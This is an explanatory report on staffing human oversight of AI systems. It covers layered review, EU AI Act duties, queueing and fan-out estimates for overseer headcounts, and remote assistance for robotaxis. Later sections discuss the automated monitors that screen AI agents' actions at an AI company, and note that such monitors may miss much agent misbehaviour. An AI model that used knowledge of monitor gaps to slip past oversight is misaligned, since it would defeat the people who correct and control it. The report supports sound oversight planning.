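# Staffing human oversight of AI systems: who the overseers are, and how they are recruited, trained and kept independent

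## What overseers of AI systems do and who does the job today

Overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) are people assigned to monitor an AI system or its maker and to intervene, or at least report, when something is wrong. A radiologist who rereads a brain scan after software has marked it is an overseer. So is a technician who notices that a hiring tool has begun to score one group of applicants lower than it did last month, and so is an official who audits the company behind the tool.

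According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve the outputs of medical AI before anyone acts on them. The usual name for this arrangement, "clinician in the loop", comes from engineering and leaves most of the job undefined, including how many outputs the clinician has to check, what she can see of the system's behaviour, and whether she may switch it off.

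### The definition and its three layers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Under this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harms less likely and less severe. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, attended by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy, law and neighbouring fields.

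The definition requires oversight to be deliberate, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count as an overseer. Someone has to assign the task to named people, train them for it and give them a place in the organisation. The definition also lets an organisation divide the work among several people. For example, an operator may watch individual outputs while a specialist handles borderline cases and a developer studies the system's behaviour over months. Passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority is called escalation.

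Gaube and colleagues rank three ways a person can contribute, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, so she has to know what is happening at that moment. In error detection, she spots a bad output and decides whether to override it, which means rejecting, changing or stopping what the system proposes. In synergy, she overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones unchanged, reliably enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone. A hospital that buys a scan-reading tool is probably hoping for synergy, but would do well to check first that its staff can detect the tool's errors.

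A single group of reviewers can't do all of this, so the framework has at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight tracks behaviour across many cases so that someone can retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces the law and the contract.

A head scan offers an example of how the layers divide the work. A patient arrives in an emergency department with a suspected brain bleed, and an AI tool analyses the CT images. The tool marks suspicious regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage, moves urgent cases up the worklist and drafts wording for the report. In this example, the patient moved during the scan, the images are blurred, and the tool gives a low probability although there is a small bleed.

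The radiologist who reports the scan is a front-line reviewer, someone who judges single outputs, actions or requests for help as they arrive. She compares the tool's output with the images, earlier scans and the clinical history. If she sees the bleed, she overrides the tool, changes the report and alerts the neurosurgeons. Her authority covers this patient. She can ignore the tool as often as she likes, but can't retrain it or withdraw it from the other radiologists on the shift.

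Senior radiologists, the clinical safety team and the system's designers make up the systemic layer. Every week or month they review alert rates, clusters of overrides, IT tickets and changes in scan processing times across many cases. If misses cluster on one scanner or began after a software update, they can limit the tool to certain patients, suspend it, or require retraining. These reviews may well help future patients, but they happen too late to help the patient being scanned now.

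Compliance officers, accreditation bodies and regulators check whether the hospital uses the tool for its approved purpose and whether the tool still performs as certified. They work from audit findings, adverse-event reports and sometimes negligence claims. The regulators among them can restrict the tool's deployment, impose sanctions or withdraw its certification. (In their general definition, Gaube and colleagues have compliance staff monitoring in real time. That fits badly with their own hospital example, where audits run on a schedule or follow an incident.)

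The weak point in this arrangement is the reporting between layers. In the hospital example, the radiologist decides whether to accept or ignore the tool's output, and she documents clinically significant discrepancies where local rules require it. If she is busy and corrects ten poor outputs without reporting them, she protects those ten patients, but the tool stays the same. The safety team's averages over thousands of scans can also hide a dangerous failure in a small group of patients, which only the person looking at the images would notice.

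The layers describe roles, and one person can hold several. Our radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it. This saves a salary, but she is then checking a tool she relies on to get through her worklist.

The framework is a conceptual scheme. Teams of the paper's contributors filled in a template for four cases (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the head scan) and reported that doing so exposed gaps. In the hiring case, they found that two people formally held oversight duties, so each might leave a problem to the other. That seems useful to know before deployment. But the people judging the template had also designed it, and they didn't measure whether anyone who used it caught more errors.

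### How people catch errors, and why they miss them

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a concept from the psychology of perception. The overseer looks for cues that point to a fault and gathers evidence until she has enough to act. The cue must be available to her, so a warning in a log that never reaches her screen is no use. She must then notice the cue and interpret it correctly.

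Her performance is measured by her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. The hit rate is the share of the tool's errors that she catches. If the tool misreads 50 out of 1,000 scans and she catches 40 of those errors, her hit rate is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly flags. If she also rejects 19 of the 950 correct readings, her false-alarm rate is 2%. (These figures, and the ones that follow from them, are invented for illustration.) A hit means catching an error by the tool, whether or not there is a bleed. For example, if the tool mistakes a harmless calcification for blood, a radiologist who rejects that reading scores a hit.

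Neither number means much without the other. A reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate and is useless. Signal detection theory therefore separates her ability to tell errors from correct outputs from her general readiness to object. The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. For 80% and 2%, d′ comes to about 2.9. Now suppose her manager tells her to be more careful, and she becomes more suspicious without getting any better at reading scans. On the standard version of the model, d′ stays at 2.9, and raising her hit rate to 90% pushes her false-alarm rate to about 5%. She catches 5 more errors per 1,000 scans and wrongly rejects about 30 more correct readings. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a missed bleed compared with the cost of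 a delayed or mistaken report.

As the tool improves, a larger share of the reviewer's objections are mistaken. If it errs on only 5 scans in 1,000, the original reviewer, who still catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct readings, will catch 4 errors and raise about 20 false alarms. About five out of six of her objections are then mistaken, although her skill hasn't changed. She and her colleagues might well begin to discount them.

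Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist might see the AI's "no bleed" result, glance at the images and sign the report. The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's ability to detect rare events the longer they watch for them. Someone watching video from driverless cars might spot a stalled vehicle in the first ten minutes of a shift but miss an identical one two hours later.

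Automation bias and the vigilance decrement can look the same in the records because both lead to missed errors, but they probably need different remedies. Automation bias can affect even the first case of the morning, and a tool's good record makes it more likely. Rest breaks might help with the vigilance decrement but would do little about misplaced trust. Management can make either effect worse. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets reward people for accepting outputs quickly, and they list time pressure, interruptions and high workload among radiologists' ordinary working conditions. They say both effects limit oversight but don't estimate by how much.

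### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes some oversight tasks legal duties for "high-risk" systems. This category includes software for ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products. The law divides the duties between the provider, which builds the system or has it built, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work.

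Article 14 is about design. Under the text of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls automation bias by name;
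- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The item on automation bias requires only that overseers be aware of it. A radiologist who knows that people over-trust software can still over-trust hers on a busy night. The article covers what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't set a minimum success rate or require anyone to measure one.

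The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the head scan, competence would mean being able to read the images without the tool, and training would cover the tool's known weaknesses, such as blurred images. Authority is the right to overrule the tool. Support is the vaguest of the four, and the article doesn't define it.

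"Necessary support" could naturally include time. In a commentary on medical AI, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list time to assess a system's outputs as a condition for meaningful oversight. Their other conditions are knowledge of the system, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital could train its radiologists and give them a written right to override the system, but schedule so many scans per hour that they cannot use either. It is unclear whether a court would count that as a failure to provide "necessary support". The article that requires this support also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so it does not specify how many overseers they need or who must employ them.

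Article 26 also gives deployers duties in the systemic layer. They must monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform both the provider or distributor and the authorities. Perkins (2026) reports in *Ethical AI in Radiology* that a speaker at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology pressed this point on hospitals, saying that responsibility doesn't rest with vendors alone.

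Many organisations seem to be some way from meeting even the staffing rule. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart is poor evidence that the person named on it understands the system or has ever overridden it.

The Act prescribes a number of people in one case. Under Article 14(5), the deployer of a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because the second person helps only by catching false matches that the first missed. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% get past both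 (0.2 × 0.2). If the same lookalike faces fool them both, as many as 20% could get through, the same as with one checker. A large exception allows EU or national law to drop the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a person serious harm.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and biometrics. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It moves the start of Articles 14 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product under Annex I. The European Commission's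 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Scan-reading software is normally a medical device, and the Act as first passed put medical devices in Annex I, so August 2028 is the likelier date for our hospital.

The same law contains two details that matter to anyone planning a workforce around these dates. For Annex I products, the Commission may limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where product law already gives equal protection. Article 14 falls inside that range and Article 26 falls outside it. The provider's design duties could therefore shrink while the hospital's duty to assign competent people stays. And systems already on the market when the rules start to apply escape them unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (A separate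 duty, to support the AI literacy of staff, already applies, in a softened form.)

### Who does the work

Few people who oversee AI systems have "oversight" in their job title. The table lists the main groups and the usual arrangement in each. Companies differ, especially in how much they let remote assistants and compliance staff do.

| Group | Task | Usual employer | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
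| Remote assistants | Advise a self-driving vehicle from a distance when it asks for help, for example at a blocked lane | The vehicle's operator or a contractor | Can answer the vehicle's question or suggest a path; the software usually keeps doing the driving |
| Contract raters of chatbot answers | Score or rank answers against written guidelines | A staffing or data-labelling firm working for the AI developer | None over an answer that a user has already received; ratings help to train and test later versions |
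| Content moderators | Decide whether posts that software or users have flagged break a platform's rules | The platform or an outsourcing firm | Can remove, restore or escalate single items; can't change the software |
| Professionals using AI in their own jobs | Check outputs while doing the work itself, as radiologists, hiring managers and air traffic controllers do | The deployer, such as a hospital | Can ignore or override an output and escalate; senior staff can often suspend the system |
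| Compliance staff | Check the system and its use against law, contract and internal policy | The deployer or the developer | Can demand evidence and corrective action; in some organisations can suspend the system |
| Outside evaluators | Test AI models or examine a company's safeguards, and report the findings | Non-profit organisations, specialist firms, government institutes | Can report or publish; usually can't stop a release themselves |

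The people who see the most outputs tend to have the least power over the system. A moderator may judge hundreds of items in a day, but each decision affects only one item, while a committee that can switch the software off may never look at an output. It is therefore more important than it looks on an organisational chart that reviewers can report problems to people with the power to act on them. This is particularly true where reviewers work for a contractor, because their terms of employment can make it harder for them to complain to the client.

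Professionals best fit the EU's description of an overseer because they usually have the expertise, and the authority to overrule the machine, before AI is introduced. In Gaube and colleagues' case study of air traffic control, for example, controllers can immediately override or ignore any AI recommendation in their sector, while their supervisors monitor several sectors and move work between them. Controllers oversee the AI by accepting or rejecting each flight path it suggests while they also keep aircraft apart, and the case study lists workload as one way this oversight can fail.

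Contract raters are a borderline case. They judge single outputs, as front-line reviewers do, but their decisions don't protect the user who received the answer. Their ratings affect the system only through training and testing, so their work is closer to the systemic layer. A company that cites its raters as evidence of human oversight is therefore making a very different claim from a hospital that cites its radiologists.

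Outside evaluators work as auditors when they examine a system or company against stated criteria and report to someone other than its operator. Some are embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Auditors' power depends mostly on who reads their reports. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may appoint independent experts and auditors to help it supervise the systems in its charge. The office can order a company to give access to its systems and can impose fines. An auditor who reports to the office has these powers behind a finding, and would lack them if publishing it alone.

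Some overseers are not employed to do the job. People with type 1 diabetes who use an automated insulin pump oversee it in real time, sometimes together with parents or a school nurse. They check the pump several times an hour, compare its readings with how they feel, and have the final say on whether to accept a suggested dose or switch the automation off. The pump often also adjusts their insulin while they sleep, when the only real-time oversight is an alarm loud enough to wake them.

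## Working out how many overseers are needed

The AI Act leaves deployers to decide how many overseers to assign. They can get a rough answer from four calculations: how many systems one person can oversee, how many people must be on duty to answer requests in time, how many employees it takes to keep one post filled day and night, and how many outputs someone must check to find a rare failure. A spreadsheet is enough for all four, but they require numbers that companies often don't collect or won't publish.

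### How many systems one person can look after

Researchers who study how people control robots call this number fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, traces the measure to work in the early 2000s by Olsen, Goodrich, Crandall and Nielsen. The formula is

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person needs to deal with the robot once they turn to it. Suppose a warehouse robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. Fan-out is 20/2 + 1 = 11 robots. By the time the operator has spent 2 minutes on each of the other ten robots, 20 minutes have passed and the first one needs help again.

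This is a ceiling, because the formula assumes identical robots that need help at evenly spaced times, and an operator who switches between them instantly and never rests. If she takes an extra minute to work out what each robot has been doing, IT rises to 3 minutes and fan-out drops below 8. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, allows for this by adding 5 seconds for taking in the situation to the 33 seconds that manual control took in trial runs. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, so one person could have handled about seven drones if every interaction had taken as long as manual control. The study then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

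Measured fan-out varies a lot with the task. In a remote search-and-rescue exercise in *Plan or not* (2014), it was 2.30 for a robot that could plan its own actions and 1.66 for one that couldn't. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes experiments with simulated robots in which Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns beyond about 8 robots. It also cites earlier work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12. Anyone planning to give each overseer 50 systems should therefore want evidence from that job before trusting the formula.

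### How many people must be on duty

The least realistic of these assumptions is probably that requests arrive evenly spaced. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning study, estimates from a single robot's records that one person helping ten such robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. But according to the study, an average doesn't limit how many robots ask for help at once or how long they wait.

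Call centres have the same problem, and the standard tool for it is the Erlang C formula, which takes its name from Agner Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. The calculation starts from the workload, a, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average handling time in hours. In an illustrative control room, vehicles send 600 requests an hour and each takes 2 minutes, so a = 20 seats' worth of work. With N people on duty (N must be larger than a), the probability that a request has to wait is

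C = T / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N−1)! + T), where T = (aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − a)

and the average wait over all requests is

W = C × s / (N − a)

where s is the average handling time. For the illustrative control room this gives:

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 95% | 91 seconds | 46% |
| 22 | 91% | 34 seconds | 21% |
| 23 | 87% | 17 seconds | 9% |
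| 24 | 83% | 9 seconds | 4% |
| 25 | 80% | 5 seconds | 2% |

Twenty people could do the work if requests came at perfectly regular intervals. In practice the queue would keep growing, because nobody would have spare time to clear a backlog. Having 21 people is hardly safer, because a 5% rise in requests, to 630 an hour, would leave them with no spare time either. With 25 people, each person is idle for a fifth of the shift. A manager looking only at how busy people are might see that as waste and cut the four extra people who keep the wait short.

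Large pools are much more efficient than small ones. Suppose the same control room splits into ten teams, each answering 60 requests an hour from its own vehicles only. With three people per team, 30 in all, vehicles would wait 53 seconds on average, ten times as long as with a single pool of 25. This is a reason to let anyone answer any request. It is also a less obvious drawback of specialisation, since every kind of request that only some people may answer has its own smaller queue.

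Erlang C assumes that requests arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate, that handling times follow a particular random pattern, and that every request waits until someone answers it. I worry more about the independence assumption in an emergency than on an ordinary day.

If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of vehicles may request help within the same few minutes, and real waits will be far longer than the formula predicts. But a vehicle that resolves its problem while waiting leaves the queue, which shortens waits.

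### How many employees it takes to fill one seat

A week has 168 hours, so

employees per round-the-clock seat = 168 / h

where h is the number of hours a week that an average employee actually spends at the desk, after breaks, holidays, sickness and training. With an illustrative 30 hours, each seat takes 5.6 employees. The 25-seat control room then needs 140 people on the payroll and the 21-seat version about 118, so cutting the wait from 91 seconds to 5 costs 22 salaries.

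*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the shifts of remote assistants at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks day and night. It was one of seven companies' replies to questions from US Senator Edward Markey about their remote assistants. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, alternating between four days on with three off and three days on with four off. That averages 42 hours a week, so exactly four people could cover a seat for all 168 hours of the week if nobody took breaks, fell ill or went on holiday. But Aurora gives its assistants lunch and other breaks, and tells them to leave the workstation during each one. If breaks took 90 minutes of every shift, and leave, sickness and training took a tenth of all shifts (both figures are illustrative), the hours each assistant covers per week (h) would fall to about 33, and each seat would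 need 5.1 people. This calculation assumes that assistants work equally well throughout a shift, which is doubtful by the eleventh hour.

Shorter shifts lead to similar numbers. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, a typical shift has 7.5 hours of active work, and remote assistants may work at most five days in a row. Five such shifts a week give 37.5 hours, or about 4.5 people per seat. If leave, sickness and training took a fifth of that time, h would be 30 hours again. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its assistants lunch and a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, which leaves 6 hours and 55 minutes of active work per shift. At five shifts a week, that would be 4.9 people per seat before any leave. A planner who allows only three people per seat, one for each eight-hour shift in a day, will therefore be badly short of staff.

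### What Waymo's headcount reveals

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best public figures for a large operation. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant on duty. At 5.6 employees per seat, Waymo would need roughly 390 assistants on its own and its contractors' payrolls, and at Aurora's bare minimum of 4 it would need 280. (About half of them work in the Philippines, which affects the wage bill more than the headcount.)

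Waymo's assistants answer a request and then return to a common pool, rather than looking after a fixed set of vehicles, so the queueing formula fits better than fan-out. If each interaction took 30 seconds, a fan-out of 43 vehicles per assistant would require every vehicle to manage alone for at least 21 minutes. Some of the 3,000 vehicles are also parked or charging at any moment, and some of the 70 assistants belong to a specialist team that handles collisions and talks to the police.

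The headcount does set an upper limit on how much help the vehicles get. Seventy people on duty at all times supply 11,760 hours a week, which is about 1.8 minutes per ride or 11 seconds per mile. Even if they were never idle, they would be far too few to drive the cars by hand.

How often the cars ask for help is much harder to infer, as two hypothetical cases show. Both assume that the 70 assistants work as one pool and that demand is steady. If requests take 30 seconds each and 60 assistants are busy at any time, they answer 7,200 requests an hour, about three per ride, and the average wait is still under 3 seconds. If requests take a minute each and only 14 assistants are busy, they answer 840 an hour, or about one for every three rides. Both cases fit Waymo's published headcount and its statement that an answer takes "a matter of seconds", but their request rates differ by a factor of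 more than eight.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies he asked (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate the workload, so they can't tell whether 70 people are more than enough or barely keep up on a Friday night. They also can't tell what a change in staffing ratio means. If Waymo's ratio rose from 43 vehicles per assistant to 80, the driving software might have improved, or vehicles might be waiting longer for help.

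The number of requests also affects safety. The senator's office cites an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, into a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerously wrong, 7,200 requests an hour would lead to about 17 dangerous answers a day, and 840 would lead to about 2. Most of these might do no harm, because Waymo's software can reject advice it judges unsafe, but it evidently didn't reject the incorrect information in the school bus case.

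The companies have reasons for their silence, and one of them seems fair to me as far as it goes.

In its reply to Markey, Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is misleading because its software resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. This is a good argument against publishing that number alone, but it doesn't apply to the number of requests that people answered, how long each took or how long the vehicle waited. Waymo's other reason, that competitors would learn how fast its engineering is improving, applies to those figures too. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but it did not disclose the total number of interactions.

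A company can also reduce the demand for assistants. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are in real time and, when they are overloaded, can call in more of them, transfer work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. Aurora designs its trucks to pull off the road safely if nobody answers. If that works as designed, a shortage of assistants will leave trucks stranded before it causes crashes.

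### How many cases to check for a rare failure

The calculations so far assume that the system knows when to ask for help. Many failures come without a request, and someone has to look for them in a sample of ordinary outputs. If a failure occurs in a share p of cases and the reviewer's hit rate is h, a randomly chosen case leads to a catch with probability p × h. The chance of catching nothing in n cases is (1 − p × h)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the sample needed for 95% confidence of catching at least one:

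n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × h) ≈ 3 / (p × h)

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases and a reviewer catches 80% of failures. Then n, the number of cases to review, is about 37,400. At 3 minutes per case, this takes about 1,870 hours, or 62 weeks for one person reviewing 30 hours a week. The developer will probably have replaced the system by then, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

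*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a version of the same rule, in which reviewers can stop checking a type of task once they have checked about 3/q cases and found no errors. Here q is the error rate below which skipping review is acceptable. If q is 1 in 10,000, that means checking 30,000 cases without finding an error. The example above adds 7,400 cases because it assumes the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors.

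False alarms add to the hours needed. If the reviewer also flags 2% of correct outputs, her 37,400 cases will produce about 750 false alarms and three real errors. Someone more senior has to tell them apart, which takes almost another 190 hours at 15 minutes per flag.

### Why reviewing everything breaks down

Software companies have already run into the limits of human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added to the product) from January 2024 to April 2026.

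The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less detailed. The share of changes that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

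The volumes are more alarming than these percentages. For every 100 changes before, there were 310 afterwards, so the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. Changes with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. This 1.7-fold rise is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. It looks as though each person had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the rest of the extra work went to quick approvals and to machines.

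He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that later had to be reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these are coarse measures that miss outages, defects nobody has noticed yet, and code that will be hard to maintain, and the study covers only one company, with an unusually generous AI budget. It shows that a company can let human review lapse on a third of its changes for several months without obvious trouble. That may be acceptable for a customer-support platform, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how to review medical software.

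AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, raise the volume much further. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on the agents doing its own research and engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 were running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. If a person spent just 10 seconds reviewing each decision, which is far too short to judge most code, Anthropic would need about 3,700 people on duty around the clock and 21,000 on the payroll.

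Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic instead uses an automated system to screen every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000. That comes to about 21,000 blocked decisions in the month. A separate system examines records of agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People review about 50 of the most serious cases each week. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one to two per 1,000 transcripts, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which a person sees about one in every one or two million. If each case took two hours, four reviewers could handle the 50 weekly cases.

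Researchers also supervise the agents they set to work, so those 50 cases aren't the only human oversight. But oversight still depends almost entirely on how well the automated filters pick out cases, and the published figures don't show how much misbehavior the filters catch. A block rate of one in 47,000 could mean that the agents almost never misbehave or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong.

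### What screening saves and what it risks

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 outputs a week, of which 100 are seriously faulty. Reviewing them all at 3 minutes each takes 5,000 hours, or 167 people at 30 hours a week, and reviewers with an 80% hit rate catch 80 faults. If an automated screen passes only 2,000 outputs to people, including 90 of the faulty ones, three or four reviewers can check them and catch 72 faults. The company misses 8 more faults but saves 98% of the labour. In practice, screening might even catch more faults, because few of the 167 reviewers would stay attentive while looking at a thousand good outputs for every bad one.

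The result depends on the screen's hit rate, which was 90% in this example. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis which found that what appears to be Anthropic's automated code reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Other checks had already missed those bugs, so they were probably harder to catch than average. But if the screen in this example caught only a third of the faults, the reviewers would find 27 a week instead of 72, and their workload would look the same.

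The natural way to notice a bad screen is to randomly check outputs that it let through. Suppose the company adds 1,000 of these checks a week, which take 50 hours. Over ten weeks, reviewers would expect to catch about one missed fault with the good screen and about five with the bad one, so they could tell the two apart after a couple of months. Random checks are impractical for very rare disasters, because the same reviewers would need some 187,000 hours to have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a million cases.

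A company can improve on random checks alone by triage, which means assigning human reviewers to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. It might require a person to approve any change to payment systems but let changes to documentation through after automated review. This works as long as the company can tell in advance which cases are dangerous. A faulty output that looks routine will be classed as low-risk, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the low-risk cases.

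Screening can also make the remaining reviewers careless. *Counting the Bandages* tested this with AI models as reviewers, so its results may not carry over to people. Errors appeared in 30% of the drafts. When told this rate, the reviewers looked up at least one source figure in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When told the rate was 3%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. The reduced checking saved 21 minutes per draft but led to 135 minutes of later damage, on the study's assumption that each error causes 600 minutes of damage. Across all versions of the experiment, the reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it. An organisation that tells its reviewers how rarely the screen is wrong should therefore make sure the number is right.

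### The human-agent ratio

Microsoft has proposed that managers track a "human-agent ratio", the balance of people to AI agents that suits a given task. It expects the ratio to vary by task, process and industry, and warns that the wrong ratio will either waste the technology or overwhelm employees. The advice is sensible, but Microsoft gives no method for finding the right ratio. Its only measured example is one of its researchers, who works with three agents.

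Few measured ratios are available from 2026, and the available figures count different things. Waymo's 43 vehicles per assistant is the clearest, though it covers a system that asks for help. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents has no matching count of the people who supervise them. OpenAI says its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, which is not a ratio either. He and colleagues measured how reviewers' workload changed, which is arguably more useful to a planner because it shows what happened to the reviews as the load rose. None of these figures comes with the overseers' hit rate, so none can show that a ratio is safe.

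The ratio is an output of the earlier calculations. Two companies with ten agents per person may have very different workloads if one company's agents need a minute of checking a day and the other's need an hour. Neglect time is harder to establish for agents than for robots. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest-running sessions of Claude Code, a coding agent, the time it worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months. If each stop took 5 minutes of a person's time, fan-out would rise from 6 to 10. But an agent can go wrong in the third minute and keep working for the other 42, so the time until it stops may be much longer than the time a person can safely ignore it.

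A person can't necessarily oversee more agents just because the agents are more capable. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and longer tasks tend to produce more work to review. Suppose an agent used to work for 20 minutes and need 2 minutes of checking, but now works for 4 hours and needs an hour of checking. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can oversee, falls from 11 to 5. A company that still assigned 11 agents to each person would have fewer than half the reviewers it needed.

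## Choosing who employs the overseers

Once a deployer knows how many overseers it needs, it must decide who will employ them. It can give the job to professionals it already employs, hire a dedicated team, pay an outside company to run an oversight centre, find freelancers through a broker, or share a centre with other deployers. The choice determines who assigns the overseers' work and who can dismiss them, which probably affects how carefully they check the AI system and whether they report problems.

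### Professionals the deployer already employs

The radiologist in the head-scan example receives the AI tool's outputs through the same worklist as her other scans. She already has the expertise to judge them and the authority to overrule them. Only the hospital can dismiss her, and it would struggle to replace her, so she risks little personally by disagreeing with the software. Where only someone who could do the job unaided would recognise a mistake, a deployer has few alternatives to this arrangement.

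Its main drawback is that it grows slowly. Radiologists take many years to train, so a hospital that buys more software has more outputs to check but no more people to check them. The software company that He and colleagues studied had the same problem when the number of code changes outgrew the number of engineers reviewing them.

This staffing model typically fails because checking is an extra duty, and staff put their main job first when time is short. A hospital can reserve hours for checking, but it is then paying for part of a dedicated team.

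### In-house teams at Tesla and Aurora

The companies that run self-driving vehicles mostly chose dedicated teams close to home. According to Tesla's reply to Markey, all its remote assistants are Tesla employees in Austin, Texas, or Palo Alto, California, and the Palo Alto staff back up the Austin robotaxi service. The assistants watch a queue of help requests, but internal software assigns each connection, so they can't connect to a car whenever they like. Aurora's assistants work in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh. Interiano, who signed Aurora's reply, writes that they are employees who qualify for an annual bonus and company shares.

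An in-house team gives the company direct control over the work. Tesla's team leads audit random requests, and if they find a gap in someone's knowledge, they take that person off duty for coaching. In-house staff can also raise problems directly with the company. Aurora's assistants can report safety problems to its safety organisation, under a policy that forbids retaliation. An assistant who sees trucks misread the same kind of road closure three times in a week can tell people who could change the software, without going through a contractor's account manager.

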